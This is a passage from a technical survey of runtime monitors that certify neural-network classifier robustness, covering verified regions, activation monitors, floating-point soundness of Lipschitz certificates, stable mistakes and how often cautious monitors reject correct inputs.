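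A monitor could also add balls while it runs. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) keeps a memory of earlier inputs with their certified regions and answers, and prevents regions with different answers from overlapping. With a camera, once a slow check has certified a radius for one frame, the monitor can accept the next few frames by distance alone if they have changed little. No human has labelled these added centres, so their balls give only the guarantee of form A.

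### LEVIS

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches for verified balls that are as large as possible. It sets a ball's radius to the distance from its centre to the nearest input that violates the requirement. To find that input, it describes the network by linear constraints with one on-off variable for each ReLU unit, a form that standard optimisation software can solve exactly.

The framework has two search strategies. LEVIS-α improves a single ball by finding boundary points in opposite directions from the centre, moving the centre to their average, and repeating until the ball touches the boundary on two sides. LEVIS-β builds a union of balls. It steps to a point just inside the edge of the current ball, measures a new ball there, and continues outwards in a chosen direction.

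The main test used a network with three inputs and fewer than 100 neurons that sets the output of generators in a small power grid. Solving for the radius exactly gave about 16 in the L-infinity norm, compared with 4.5 from a Lipschitz bound. LEVIS-β found 52 balls for this network, with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 and a median of 0.42. The small balls lie along the boundary of the safe region, where it takes many of them to fill the gaps.

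The image classifiers had 894 neurons, but on MNIST that total seems to include the 784 input values. The MNIST network has two hidden layers of 50 units and ten outputs, so only 100 ReLU units made the problem hard. A faster approximate solver took 1.34 seconds per ball on MNIST and 5.96 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.48 and 17.47 seconds for the exact solver. With the approximate solver, computing a ball around each of the 60,000 MNIST training pictures would take about 22 hours, which is practical before deployment. The balls are small, though. One around a picture of a 7 had a radius of 0.1, and most of the balls LEVIS-β found on MNIST had radii below 0.07. Chehade and colleagues give no figure for coverage on either task.

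The fast solver may stop at an adversarial input that is not the nearest one, which makes the ball too large and therefore unsafe. Chehade and colleagues measured a gap of at most 0.004 from the best solution, but larger gaps are possible, and even 0.004 is not negligible for a radius of 0.07. Before using such a ball in a monitor, engineers should confirm it with a sound verifier at a slightly smaller radius.

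LEVIS-β also weakens the link to human judgement, because most of its centres are points that the search reached and no person has labelled. Each new ball preserves the network's answer, but a long chain of balls can end far from the labelled picture where it began. The proof that LEVIS-α's search converges covers only convex regions, and Chehade and colleagues note that the search can oscillate between two regions joined by a bottleneck.

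### Later work on verified regions

Newer methods use shapes other than balls to describe the region where the network gives a required answer. They approximate this region because computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) uses CROWN-style linear bounds. Over a chosen range of inputs, each bound is a linear function that never exceeds the margin. The answer is proved wherever that function is positive, and these inputs form a flat-sided region called a polytope. The program then splits the range in two by the sign of one ReLU's input, which removes the looseness that this unit adds to the bound, and bounds each part again. The union of polytopes grows with every split, and the program uses random samples to estimate what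 share of the true region the union covers.

A monitor could test a live input against such a polytope by evaluating a few inequalities. The polytopes are sound, so gaps between them can cause only false rejections. The method now works on convolutional networks, which its predecessor could not handle. But its image experiments concern patch attacks, where the pixels inside a small square vary and the rest of the picture stays fixed. These inputs span a far smaller range than those a camera might record.

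Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up soundness for speed. They train decision trees to propose boxes of inputs, then test each box on n random points and keep it if the network gives the required answer on all of them. With

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

a box that passes has the required answer on at least a share R of its volume, with confidence 1 − δ. For R = 99% and δ = 0.001, that takes 688 points. The remaining 1% of the box may still contain wrong answers. A monitor that trusted the box could falsely accept those inputs, and an attacker could search for them. This is acceptable for the uses that Marzari and colleagues have in mind, such as debugging a model, but not for a pessimistic monitor.

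### Comparing live inputs with earlier ones

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* presents Clemont, a tool that also searches stored inputs for neighbours, but the stored inputs are ones the system has already processed in use. When a new input lies within ε of an old one but gets a dissimilar output, Clemont raises an alarm and returns all the conflicting old inputs for a person to examine.

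The simplest search compares the new input with every stored one. A k-d tree avoids some of this work by repeatedly dividing the space in two. A method called SNN sorts the inputs by a key and skips those whose keys are far from the new input's, which is safe because two inputs' keys never differ by more than their L2 distance. Both methods need an index that is slow to update, so Clemont keeps recent inputs in a short list, searches that list directly, and rebuilds the index only at intervals. A fourth method, for L-infinity only, divides the space into cells of width ε and records the occupied cells in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure. Two inputs in the same cell must be close, while inputs in adjacent cells need an exact comparison. Inputs are close in L-infinity only if they are close in every pixel, so Clemont can also split the pixels among several processors and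 keep only the neighbours that all of them find.

The tests covered image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and models that use German credit, census and criminal-justice data to make decisions about people. On CIFAR-10, the k-d tree took 6.1 milliseconds per image, or 1.9 with 16 threads. On ImageNet, with about 150,000 values per image, it took 37.7 seconds, or 0.62 seconds with 16 threads, and used at least 65 gigabytes of memory. Direct comparison was faster than every index on these benchmarks because the histories were short. The longest run used 10.5 million entries from HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, with 12 or 24 values each. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for robustness caused about 80% fewer alarms than ordinary ones, but on CIFAR-100 they caused 8% fewer.

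With an exact search, a Clemont alarm on a classifier is always genuine, because two inputs within ε of each other have been classified differently and so both have a true radius below ε. Without an alarm, an input may still have a true radius below ε, because the monitor has examined only the inputs that arrived. The paper proves more generally that a run without violations does not imply that the classifier is robust.

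The image tests also overstate how well the method works as a defence. Some pictures in each stream were deliberately altered, so the monitor could receive both an original and its altered copy. A real attacker would send only the altered copy. Natural pictures are rarely within ε of each other, except in video, so Clemont would usually have no nearby picture to compare the copy with.

If an approximate search misses a neighbour, a form B monitor therefore raises a needless alarm, while Clemont fails to raise a needed one.

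### Enlarging the accepted region

Activation monitors compare inputs by the activations they produce inside the network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which ReLU units in a late layer are on for each correctly classified training picture. The monitor raises an alarm if a live picture produces a pattern not stored for the predicted class. Exact matching was too strict. On a traffic-sign classifier, the monitor for stop signs raised alarms on 32.9% of validation pictures, about nine tenths of which the network had classified correctly. Accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in up to three units cut the alarms to 4.6% of pictures, and the network had misclassified just over half of those.

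Cheng's later monitor, in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, enlarges the accepted region by using interval bounds to find every value that the monitored units could take if a training picture changed by up to Δ. It does this for each training picture and accepts all of those values, so an alarm proves that no training picture lies within Δ of the live one. In a laboratory driving task, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before. A false alarm here is a warning raised while the vehicle is in the conditions it was designed for, not a false rejection by a radius monitor. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few warnings of any kind.

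A pessimistic radius monitor can use the same interval bounds, but loose bounds can make it reject robust inputs, while they can make an activation monitor accept inputs that are not robust. In the two-unit network from earlier, the intervals around (2, 1) for changes of up to 0.7 are 1.6 to 4.4 for "pedestrian" and 0 to 2.4 for "vehicle". They overlap, so a radius monitor falsely rejects (2, 1). An activation monitor built from (2, 1) accepts any input whose two values fall in these ranges, including (2, −0.2), whose values are 1.8 and 2.2. The network classifies that input as "vehicle", but a change of just over 0.2 would turn it into "pedestrian".

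Looser bounds therefore make a radius monitor reject more inputs but an activation monitor accept more. The same holds for activation monitors without Cheng's enlargement. *Outside the Box* (2019) notes that a box drawn around the training activations never rejects a training input, but a point inside the box may belong to another class. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) gives an example in which a single box also accepts an input unlike any of the training data. An engineer can use such a monitor to detect unfamiliar scenes, but cannot infer anything about an input's robustness radius from its acceptance.

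## Can an accepted answer still be wrong?

An accepted answer can be wrong for two reasons. The certificate may be false, because the monitor classified the answer as stable within ε when it isn't. Or the certificate may be true, but the network gives the same wrong label to the input and everything near it. Better code and arithmetic can prevent the first kind of error but not the second.

### Norms that come out too small

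A Lipschitz certificate relies on the spectral norms of the network's layers, which programs can only approximate. The certificate is valid only if the program has not underestimated these norms.

Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the layer's weight matrix and Mᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Each step turns v towards the direction that M stretches most, and the program uses the factor by which M stretches the latest v as its estimate of the spectral norm. The spectral norm is the most that M can stretch any vector, so the estimate approaches it from below. If v starts at right angles to the direction that M stretches most, it may never turn to that direction.

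Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm. After the last step, the program computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then takes one square root for each step to undo the squaring.

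Suppose a layer doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, and the gap between the top two scores is the layer's first output. The layer's norm is 2. At the input (1, 0), the gap is 2 and the true radius is 1. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

| Steps | Norm by power iteration | Resulting radius | Norm by Gram iteration | Resulting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
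| 1 | 1.96 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 1.001 | 2.001 | 0.9995 |

After one step of power iteration, a monitor would accept this input at ε = 1.02, although the exact monitor would reject it. More steps shrink the error, but however many are run, it can still cause a false acceptance. With Gram iteration, the error can only cause false rejections.

### A certifier with a proof

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the certifier code that Leino and colleagues published, which used power iteration. The first was the bug that made an ordinary digit classifier look robust at ε = 1.58. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a small constant whenever it rescaled a vector, and this shrank the estimated norm of layers with very small weights. Second, the check ignored every label whose score equalled the top label's, so it certified inputs with all scores equal at any ε, even though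 such inputs lie exactly on a boundary. Third, rounding turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with extremely small weights into zero.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. They proved that if the program certifies a list of scores at ε, then every input that produces those scores keeps its label under every change up to ε. The proof covers the code from the norms to the final comparison and assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. The program calculates with exact fractions. Where it shortens a number to save time, it adds the largest possible error to the bound.

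The proved program lost very few certificates in exchange for this safety. On a digit classifier at ε = 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test images, and the earlier code certified 95.76%. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% were robust. On CIFAR-10 the two programs differed by 0.30 percentage points. The earlier code was therefore almost right on ordinary networks, and a comparison on those alone would not have exposed its large errors on unusual ones.

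Using exact fractions made the constants slow to compute. This took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, though certifying each output then took only about 8 milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the proof, which assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers, while deployed networks round their calculations.

### Rounding in the deployed network

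Computers usually store weights and scores in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits, 24 in the common 32-bit format. That format rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, so it computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0, while the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of the terms also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on a given machine. To show the difference, they built digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or the order of additions. With the same weights, one network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. On one graphics card, processing ten images at a time instead of one switched the network between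 these two accuracies.

They then ran ten verifier set-ups on these networks, including methods based on intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds. They tested each set-up on four kinds of hidden behaviour, and all ten missed at least two. Because these networks were built to deceive, the experiment does not show how often rounding invalidates a certificate for an ordinary network. The result matters to anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to check it.

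Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the machine always adds in the same known order and the verifier uses that order and the same precision and rounding rule. They offer no method for machines on which the order varies, as it often does when many processors share the work. A monitor should at least check the scores from the same run the system acts on. If it recomputes them on another processor, it may certify an answer the system never received.

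Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can make a Lipschitz certificate false, even though such certificates usually underestimate the radius. Murray tested the proved certifier of Tobler and colleagues on their own three networks and found false certificates for each, but only at tolerances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual tolerances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no false certificates.

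Murray then altered the weights to greatly increase the network's rounding errors while barely changing its output in exact arithmetic. The altered digit classifier still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the total. The certifier cannot detect these failures because it does not check the size of the rounding errors.

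### Correcting for rounding

Using a larger Lipschitz constant does not solve the problem. The change it allows shrinks to nothing as two inputs approach each other, while rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close they are. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant, L, and subtracts the rounding errors separately. For each rival label, the check becomes

gap − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

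E₁ bounds how much rounding can have changed the gap at the live input, and E₂ bounds the same change at every other input in the ball. Both are necessary because the proof goes from the computed gap at the live input to the exact gap there, then to the exact gap at another input in the ball, and finally to the computed gap at that input. If the computed gap is 2 and L·ε = 1.6, the monitor accepts when each error term is 0.1, because 2 − 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.2 is positive. It rejects when each is 0.25, because the result is then −0.1.

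The program calculates the error terms layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds a new rounding error that grows with the size of the numbers it handles. The program also checks that no number exceeds the largest value the format can store. The bound on each layer's rounding error holds for any order of addition, so it covers the variation in order that concerned Szász and colleagues. However, the computer-checked version of the proof assumes one fixed order.

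Murray also describes a tighter version that runs the network a second time on the same input in 64-bit arithmetic, measures how far the two runs differ, and uses the measurements in place of some of the worst-case limits. The table shows the share of test inputs certified in each case.

| Dataset | No correction | With correction | With correction and measurements | Certificates lost, without and with measurements |
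|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% | 0.3%, 0.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% | 1.8%, 0.8% |
| EMNIST (62 characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% | 1.3%, 0.6% |
| EMNIST (47 characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% | 4.7%, 1.9% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% | 7.4%, 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% | 59%, 29% |

Most of the lost certificates on these ordinary networks were probably valid, so the correction mainly causes false rejections. The 62-character network loses very few certificates even though it has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network, so network size does not explain the loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the margin for disturbances grows with the tolerance ε. CIFAR-10 pictures have many more values, so their input vector is about 207 times as long as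 the tolerance, compared with 35 times for the characters.

The correction is fast enough for a live monitor. Murray's program took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, with or without the measurements. Murray proposes taking the measurements in tests before deployment, but the theorem holds for any single input, so a monitor could also take them live if there is time for a second run. Computing the constants for CIFAR-10 took 20 seconds, down from 19 hours, because the program runs Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adds the possible rounding error to the result.

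Rounding affects bound propagation more, since each of its many products needs its own allowance for rounding error. Murray tested GPUPoly, a bound-propagation tool, accounting for 32-bit rounding in a way that was deliberately too lenient. The share of CIFAR-10 pictures that GPUPoly both certified and classified correctly still fell from 41.26% to 3.00%.

The correction removes no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but removes all of them in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a problem for small devices, which often use short number formats to save power. Murray's theory also does not cover some shortcuts that specialised chips use, and although the theory has a machine-checked proof, the program does not.

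### A true certificate for too weak a claim

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) studies decoders that use brain signals to infer which movement a person is imagining. For each of nine people, a check confirmed that the decoder's output moved by no more than L·ε. Yet one decoder's accuracy fell by 25.7% under attack at ε = 0.25.

The check never compared how far the scores can move with the margin, though Bindra presents this as a gap between certification and safety. If the scores can move by 5 and the margin is 2, the limit of 5 is correct but the answer can still change. A pessimistic monitor would reject that input. The result is a reason to be careful with the word "certificate", which can describe a much weaker claim than that the answer is stable.

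### Stable mistakes

To see how a stable answer can be wrong, imagine every possible picture arranged along a line from 0 to 10. People would switch from "vehicle" to "pedestrian" at 4, but the network switches at 6:

```
position    0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
people      vehicle         | pedestrian
network     vehicle                 | pedestrian
```

At a tolerance of 1.5, an exact monitor makes these decisions:

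| Position | People say | Network's answer | Radius | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | pedestrian | pedestrian | 3 | accepts |
| 6.5 | pedestrian | pedestrian | 0.5 | rejects |
| 4.2 | pedestrian | vehicle | 1.8 | accepts |
| 3 | vehicle | vehicle | 3 | accepts |

The radius is the distance to 6 and doesn't depend on the point 4, so the monitor accepts the misclassified pedestrian at 4.2 and rejects the correctly classified one at 6.5. Misclassified inputs tend to have smaller radii, so a monitor catches some of them, but a large radius doesn't prove that the label is correct.

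A tighter robustness certificate can't rule out a wrong answer. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers whose score equals the exact distance to the decision boundary, but a misclassified input can still be far from that boundary. Certifying correctness would require the true label while the system runs, and they know of no approach that comes close.

Unfamiliar inputs make this worse, because a classifier has to choose one of its labels even for a scene unlike anything in its training data. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an earlier evolutionary search that produced images people could not recognise but a trained network classified with high confidence. High confidence is not the same as a large radius, but an unfamiliar input can have both. Suppose the training data of the linear classifier from earlier, with its score of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, all lay near the origin. The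 input (30, 40) is far from all of that data, yet its score is 245 and its radius is 49. A tolerance high enough to reject this input would also reject many familiar ones.

A disturbance larger than ε can also move an input far into the wrong region. For example, a disturbance of size 3 straight across the boundary would move the pedestrian at (3, 1), whose radius is 1.6, to (1.2, −1.4). The classifier labels that point "vehicle" with a radius of 1.4, so a monitor with ε = 1.2 accepts the wrong answer.

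The monitor still makes such a mistake harder to cause. An input that is accepted with a wrong answer has a ball of radius at least ε around it, and this ball cannot overlap the one around the clean input, so the disturbance must be at least r(x) + ε. In the example that is 2.8, whereas without a monitor a disturbance just over 1.6 would be enough.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

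The picture at position 3 is correctly classified as a vehicle, but its ball of radius 1.5 reaches 4.5, and people would call everything beyond 4 a pedestrian. The network classifies the whole ball as "vehicle", so the monitor certifies that the answer stays constant, although it should change at 4.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that networks trained to resist small changes were more prone to this error than ordinary ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured it on a certified digit classifier in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For 87% of the test images, the classifier provably gave the right label to every picture within an L-infinity distance of 0.4, assuming the true label stayed the same. They altered 100 digits within that limit, partly by moving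 them towards similar digits of another class, and asked people to label the results.

| Tolerance | How they altered the digits | Pictures to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

At a tolerance of 0.4, the certified network agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered pictures and 12% of those altered by hand. Its certificates were valid, but the tolerance was too large for the task, because a ball of that size could contain pictures with different true labels. If the network gives every picture in such a ball the same label, it must get some of them wrong.

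A smaller tolerance avoids the worst of this. The gap between classes in a dataset cannot prove that a tolerance is safe, because pictures outside the dataset may lie closer together. This applies even to CIFAR-10, where the gap in the training pictures is well above the usual tolerance. Tramèr and colleagues turned a "3" into a "5" by changing just 20 pixels, and found the extra vulnerability even in networks trained for tolerances below 0.1.

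Choosing another norm doesn't remove the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird plainly visible. They prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance, one could label any picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest example.

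How much this matters for a monitor depends on where the change comes from. If sensor noise makes a "3" look like a "5", the object in front of the camera is still a "3", so the network's answer of "3" is still correct. If someone wrote a "5" that lies within ε of a "3", keeping that answer is an error. The monitor receives the same pixels in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

### When a counterexample is not an error

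Conversely, the true label can change inside the ball and the network can change its answer to match, yet the verifier still reports a counterexample. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call this a false positive, because a domain expert would not regard it as a violation, and set out to measure how often it happens. By the definitions used so far, the monitor's rejection is correct, since the radius is below ε.

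They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three networks per dataset. People could not judge thousands of counterexamples, so they used a group of other classifiers in place of the expert, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label was acceptable for an image if about 30% of the group assigned it. A counterexample was a false positive if the tested network's label was acceptable.

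Afzal and colleagues report rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these match only one network and tolerance per dataset. Adding up all their results gives 5.7% and 3.4%. They checked the cases behind the reported rates by hand.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples checked | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the group | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, real errors according to people | 13 | 4 |
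| Further false positives that the group had missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives according to people | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match its counts. Either way, roughly nine in ten counterexamples were real errors, so only a small share of the counterexamples that verifiers report are ambiguous pictures.

Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the requirement to let the network give any label that the group accepts for the original picture. On one digit classifier, this reduced the share of false positives to 3.2% and raised the number of verified images from 294 to 307. The gain is small, and a monitor can use this version only if the acceptable labels lead to the same action. For example, a braking system needs a definite answer when a picture might show a pedestrian or a vehicle.

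### Disturbances outside the ball

A small tolerance in L2 or L-infinity covers faint noise, but many ordinary changes that people would hardly consider large exceed it. The table gives approximate sizes of such changes for a 28 by 28 picture with brightness from 0 to 1. Typical tolerances for such pictures are 0.1 in L-infinity and 0.3 in L2.

| Disturbance | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| A thin white stroke, 20 pixels long, moves sideways by one pixel | 1 | 6.3 |
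| Light haze blends 20% pale grey (0.8) into a black picture | 0.16 | 4.5 |
| A sensor fault turns one row of black pixels white | 1 | 5.3 |

Rotation resembles the moving stroke because it shifts most edges by a pixel or more. The monitor checks a small ball around the rotated or hazy picture. If it accepts, the answer is stable within that ball, but the clear, upright picture lies far outside it and may have a different label.

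Raising ε to cover these changes would make the monitor useless. On a photograph with 150,000 values, brightening each value by 0.05 is an L2 change of about 19, as large as the change that turned the goldfinch into a pineapple. A ball large enough to include the brightened photograph therefore also includes pictures of other objects.

A better approach is to describe the disturbance directly. If haze blends a share t of grey g into the clean picture x, the live picture is x′ = (1 − t)x + tg. Solving for x gives

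x = g + (x′ − g)/(1 − t)

As t runs from 0 to 0.2, the possible clean pictures form a straight line segment that starts at the live picture. Bound propagation can start from this segment instead of a ball. The segment is a far smaller set, even though its ends are far apart. Real fog thickens with distance, so this simple model would need refinement. Rotations follow a curved path, which a program can cover with many small boxes, each containing a narrow range of angles.

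### Checks for each cause

Stable mistakes and unexpected disturbances require information that the robustness monitor doesn't have. Each check in the table supplies some of it.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Check that addresses it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | proved code, norms bounded from above, a rounding correction for the format in use | the hardware departs from the assumed arithmetic |
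| Unfamiliar input | an activation monitor, or a required match with labelled reference pictures | the input produces familiar activations |
| Input moved deep into a wrong region | comparison with a second sensor or with earlier frames | the disturbance affects every source |
| True label changes within ε | people label altered pictures before engineers fix ε | a closer example that nobody tried |
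| Rotation or fog | verification over a range of angles or densities | the real change doesn't fit the model |
| Sensor fault | self-tests of the sensor, comparison with a second sensor | a fault that looks like a real scene |

A second classifier is a limited substitute for several of these checks, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistakes. When Afzal and colleagues' nine classifiers of digits judged an answer acceptable, people disagreed in 13 of 48 cases. A radar or laser scanner measures something different from a camera, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the camera's. An engineer who can add only one extra check for stable mistakes should probably choose one of these sensors. Mistakes that get past every check add to the residual hazard, even if the robustness monitor has never made a false acceptance.

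## How many good inputs does a cautious monitor reject?

A good input is one that the network classifies correctly. In the experiments below, a pessimistic monitor would reject from about 3% of good inputs, on handwritten digits with a very small tolerance, to about half, on small photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the rejected inputs do lie too close to a decision boundary, so rejecting them is not an error.

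### Why a monitor rejects a correct answer

Four causes account for the rejections, and engineers can measure each of them on a labelled test set.

| Cause | Would the exact monitor reject the input too? | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The true radius is below ε | yes | an attack finds a different answer within ε |
| The bound is loose | no | a complete verifier proves the input robust |
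| The estimate includes a statistical margin | no | the check passes with many more samples |
| The check runs out of time | no | the same check passes when it can finish |

Only the last three cause false rejections. All four lower availability, because the system loses a correct answer each time.

The zonotope check could not confirm a distance of 0.9 on the two-unit network because its bound was too loose, and Murray's allowance for rounding errors loosens a bound further. Randomized smoothing and RRISE both subtract a statistical margin. Time limits matter most for a cascade that ends with an exact solver.

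Suppose a monitor with a deterministic bound and a 33-millisecond limit checks 1,000 correctly classified pictures and accepts 700. An attack finds counterexamples for 180 of the 300 rejected pictures. When the engineers let the interrupted checks finish, 40 of the rejected pictures pass. A complete verifier with ten minutes per picture proves another 50 robust and leaves 30 undecided. The monitor has therefore made between 90 and 120 false rejections, and the exact monitor would accept between 790 and 820 pictures.

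The same reasoning brackets the exact figure on any test set:

share certified ≤ share with a true radius of at least ε ≤ share that survives the attack

A better verifier raises the lower limit, and a better attack lowers the upper one. With the same network and ε, a better check could raise the acceptance rate by at most the gap between the two limits.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), a network trained for certification classified 81.6% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. With an L-infinity tolerance of 2/255 (two grey levels out of 255), it still classified 70.6% correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and a complete verifier with a time limit certified 64.4%. So out of every 100 pictures, about 11 had a correct answer that an attack could change, and about 6 more were undecided, because the attacks failed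 and the verifier did not certify them.

The bracket can also be almost useless. De Palma tested a network of the same design trained on adversarial examples but not on certified bounds. It did better on both of the usual measures, classifying 88.2% of pictures correctly without an attack and 73.3% under attack. Yet the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test pictures. The exact monitor might accept most of this network's answers, but a pessimistic monitor using that verifier would reject nearly all of them.

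### An early test of the radius as a filter

In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested whether the radius can separate good inputs from bad ones while a network is in use. They trained small networks in the ordinary way and computed L-infinity radii for 100 correctly classified pictures, 100 misclassified pictures and four groups of 100 adversarial examples. Two groups came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the pixels in a single step of fixed size, here 0.05 or 0.1. The other two came from the Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Carlini–Wagner uses full knowledge of the network, while HopSkipJump uses only its predicted labels.

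Computing exact radii was feasible only for a network with three hidden layers of 30 units, which classified 95.8% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The approximate check, based on zonotopes, took less than a second instead of 11 seconds, and its nonzero radii were 44% to 100% of the exact ones. The approximate radii also separated the groups well. In a sample of ten pictures per group, they averaged 0.0227 for correctly classified digits, 0.0056 for misclassified digits and 0.0009 for HopSkipJump's adversarial examples.

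Liu and colleagues then tested a convolutional network that classified 98.6% of the digits correctly. Several days of computation did not produce exact radii for this network, so they used only the approximate check. The table shows the results for the first 100 pictures in each group.

| Threshold (ε) | Correctly classified: accepted | Misclassified: rejected | FGSM with step 0.1: rejected | Carlini–Wagner: rejected |
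|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100% | 14% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.006 | 100% | 49% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 97% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.012 | 92% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 87% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.016 | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.01, the filter rejected 3% of the correctly classified digits, 75% of the misclassified ones and between 95% and 100% of each group of adversarial examples. This is a good result, but the network makes so few mistakes that, at these rates, the filter would still reject more correctly classified digits (about 296 of the 10,000 in the test set) than misclassified ones (about 104).

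The samples are small, so three rejections in 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, although a second, random sample gave a similar 4%. Without exact radii, nobody can tell how many of the three rejections were false. The average approximate radius of correctly classified digits also fell from 0.0227 on the smallest fully connected network to 0.0101 on the largest, but without exact radii it is unclear whether the larger network was less robust or the bound was looser.

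The filter worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where the network classified only 73.7% of the pictures correctly. The radius averaged 0.0017 for correctly classified pictures, and 0.0017 and 0.0016 for the two FGSM groups. In a version of the network with a different type of unit, the radius averaged 0.0029 for adversarial examples from the larger FGSM step, higher than the 0.0025 for correctly classified pictures. No threshold can separate groups that overlap this much. Each average covers only ten pictures, but the results for 100 pictures showed the same overlap.

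Liu and colleagues blame the network's low accuracy, which they think leaves large "holes" for adversarial examples. The design of the attacks probably matters too. An attack that minimizes the change to the input stops just past the decision boundary, where the radius is bound to be tiny. FGSM takes a step of fixed size and can land deeper in the wrong region. So the 100% rejection rates for Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump are partly due to those attacks minimizing the change.

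None of the attacks tried to get past the filter. An attacker who knew about it could move the picture further into the wrong region until its radius exceeded the threshold. To counter this, Liu and colleagues propose a second test, based on their finding that the radii of correctly classified inputs followed a normal distribution on 25 of 34 networks. The monitor keeps the last 50 accepted inputs and checks whether adding a new one makes the distribution of radii look less normal.

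However, their rule accepts an input if it passes either test, so an adversarial example with a large enough radius gets through regardless of the distribution. The second test can recover good inputs that the radius test rejects. With a threshold of 0.014, the radius test alone rejected 13 of 100 correctly classified digits. The combined rule rejected only 3, and it caught all 400 adversarial examples when they arrived in one block. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the stream, the combined rule rejected 5 correctly classified digits on average and missed some adversarial examples.

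The experiment shows that ordinary networks have small certified radii. On the convolutional network, no picture in any group had an approximate radius above 0.04, so a monitor with a tolerance of 0.1, a common choice for MNIST, would have rejected every picture.

### Certified accuracy as an acceptance rate

A form A monitor's acceptance rate on clean test pictures is the share that it certifies at ε. Papers usually report certified accuracy instead, which is the share of pictures that are both correctly classified and certified. Brau and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on the share that are correctly classified and truly robust. Dividing certified accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives the share of good inputs that the monitor accepts.

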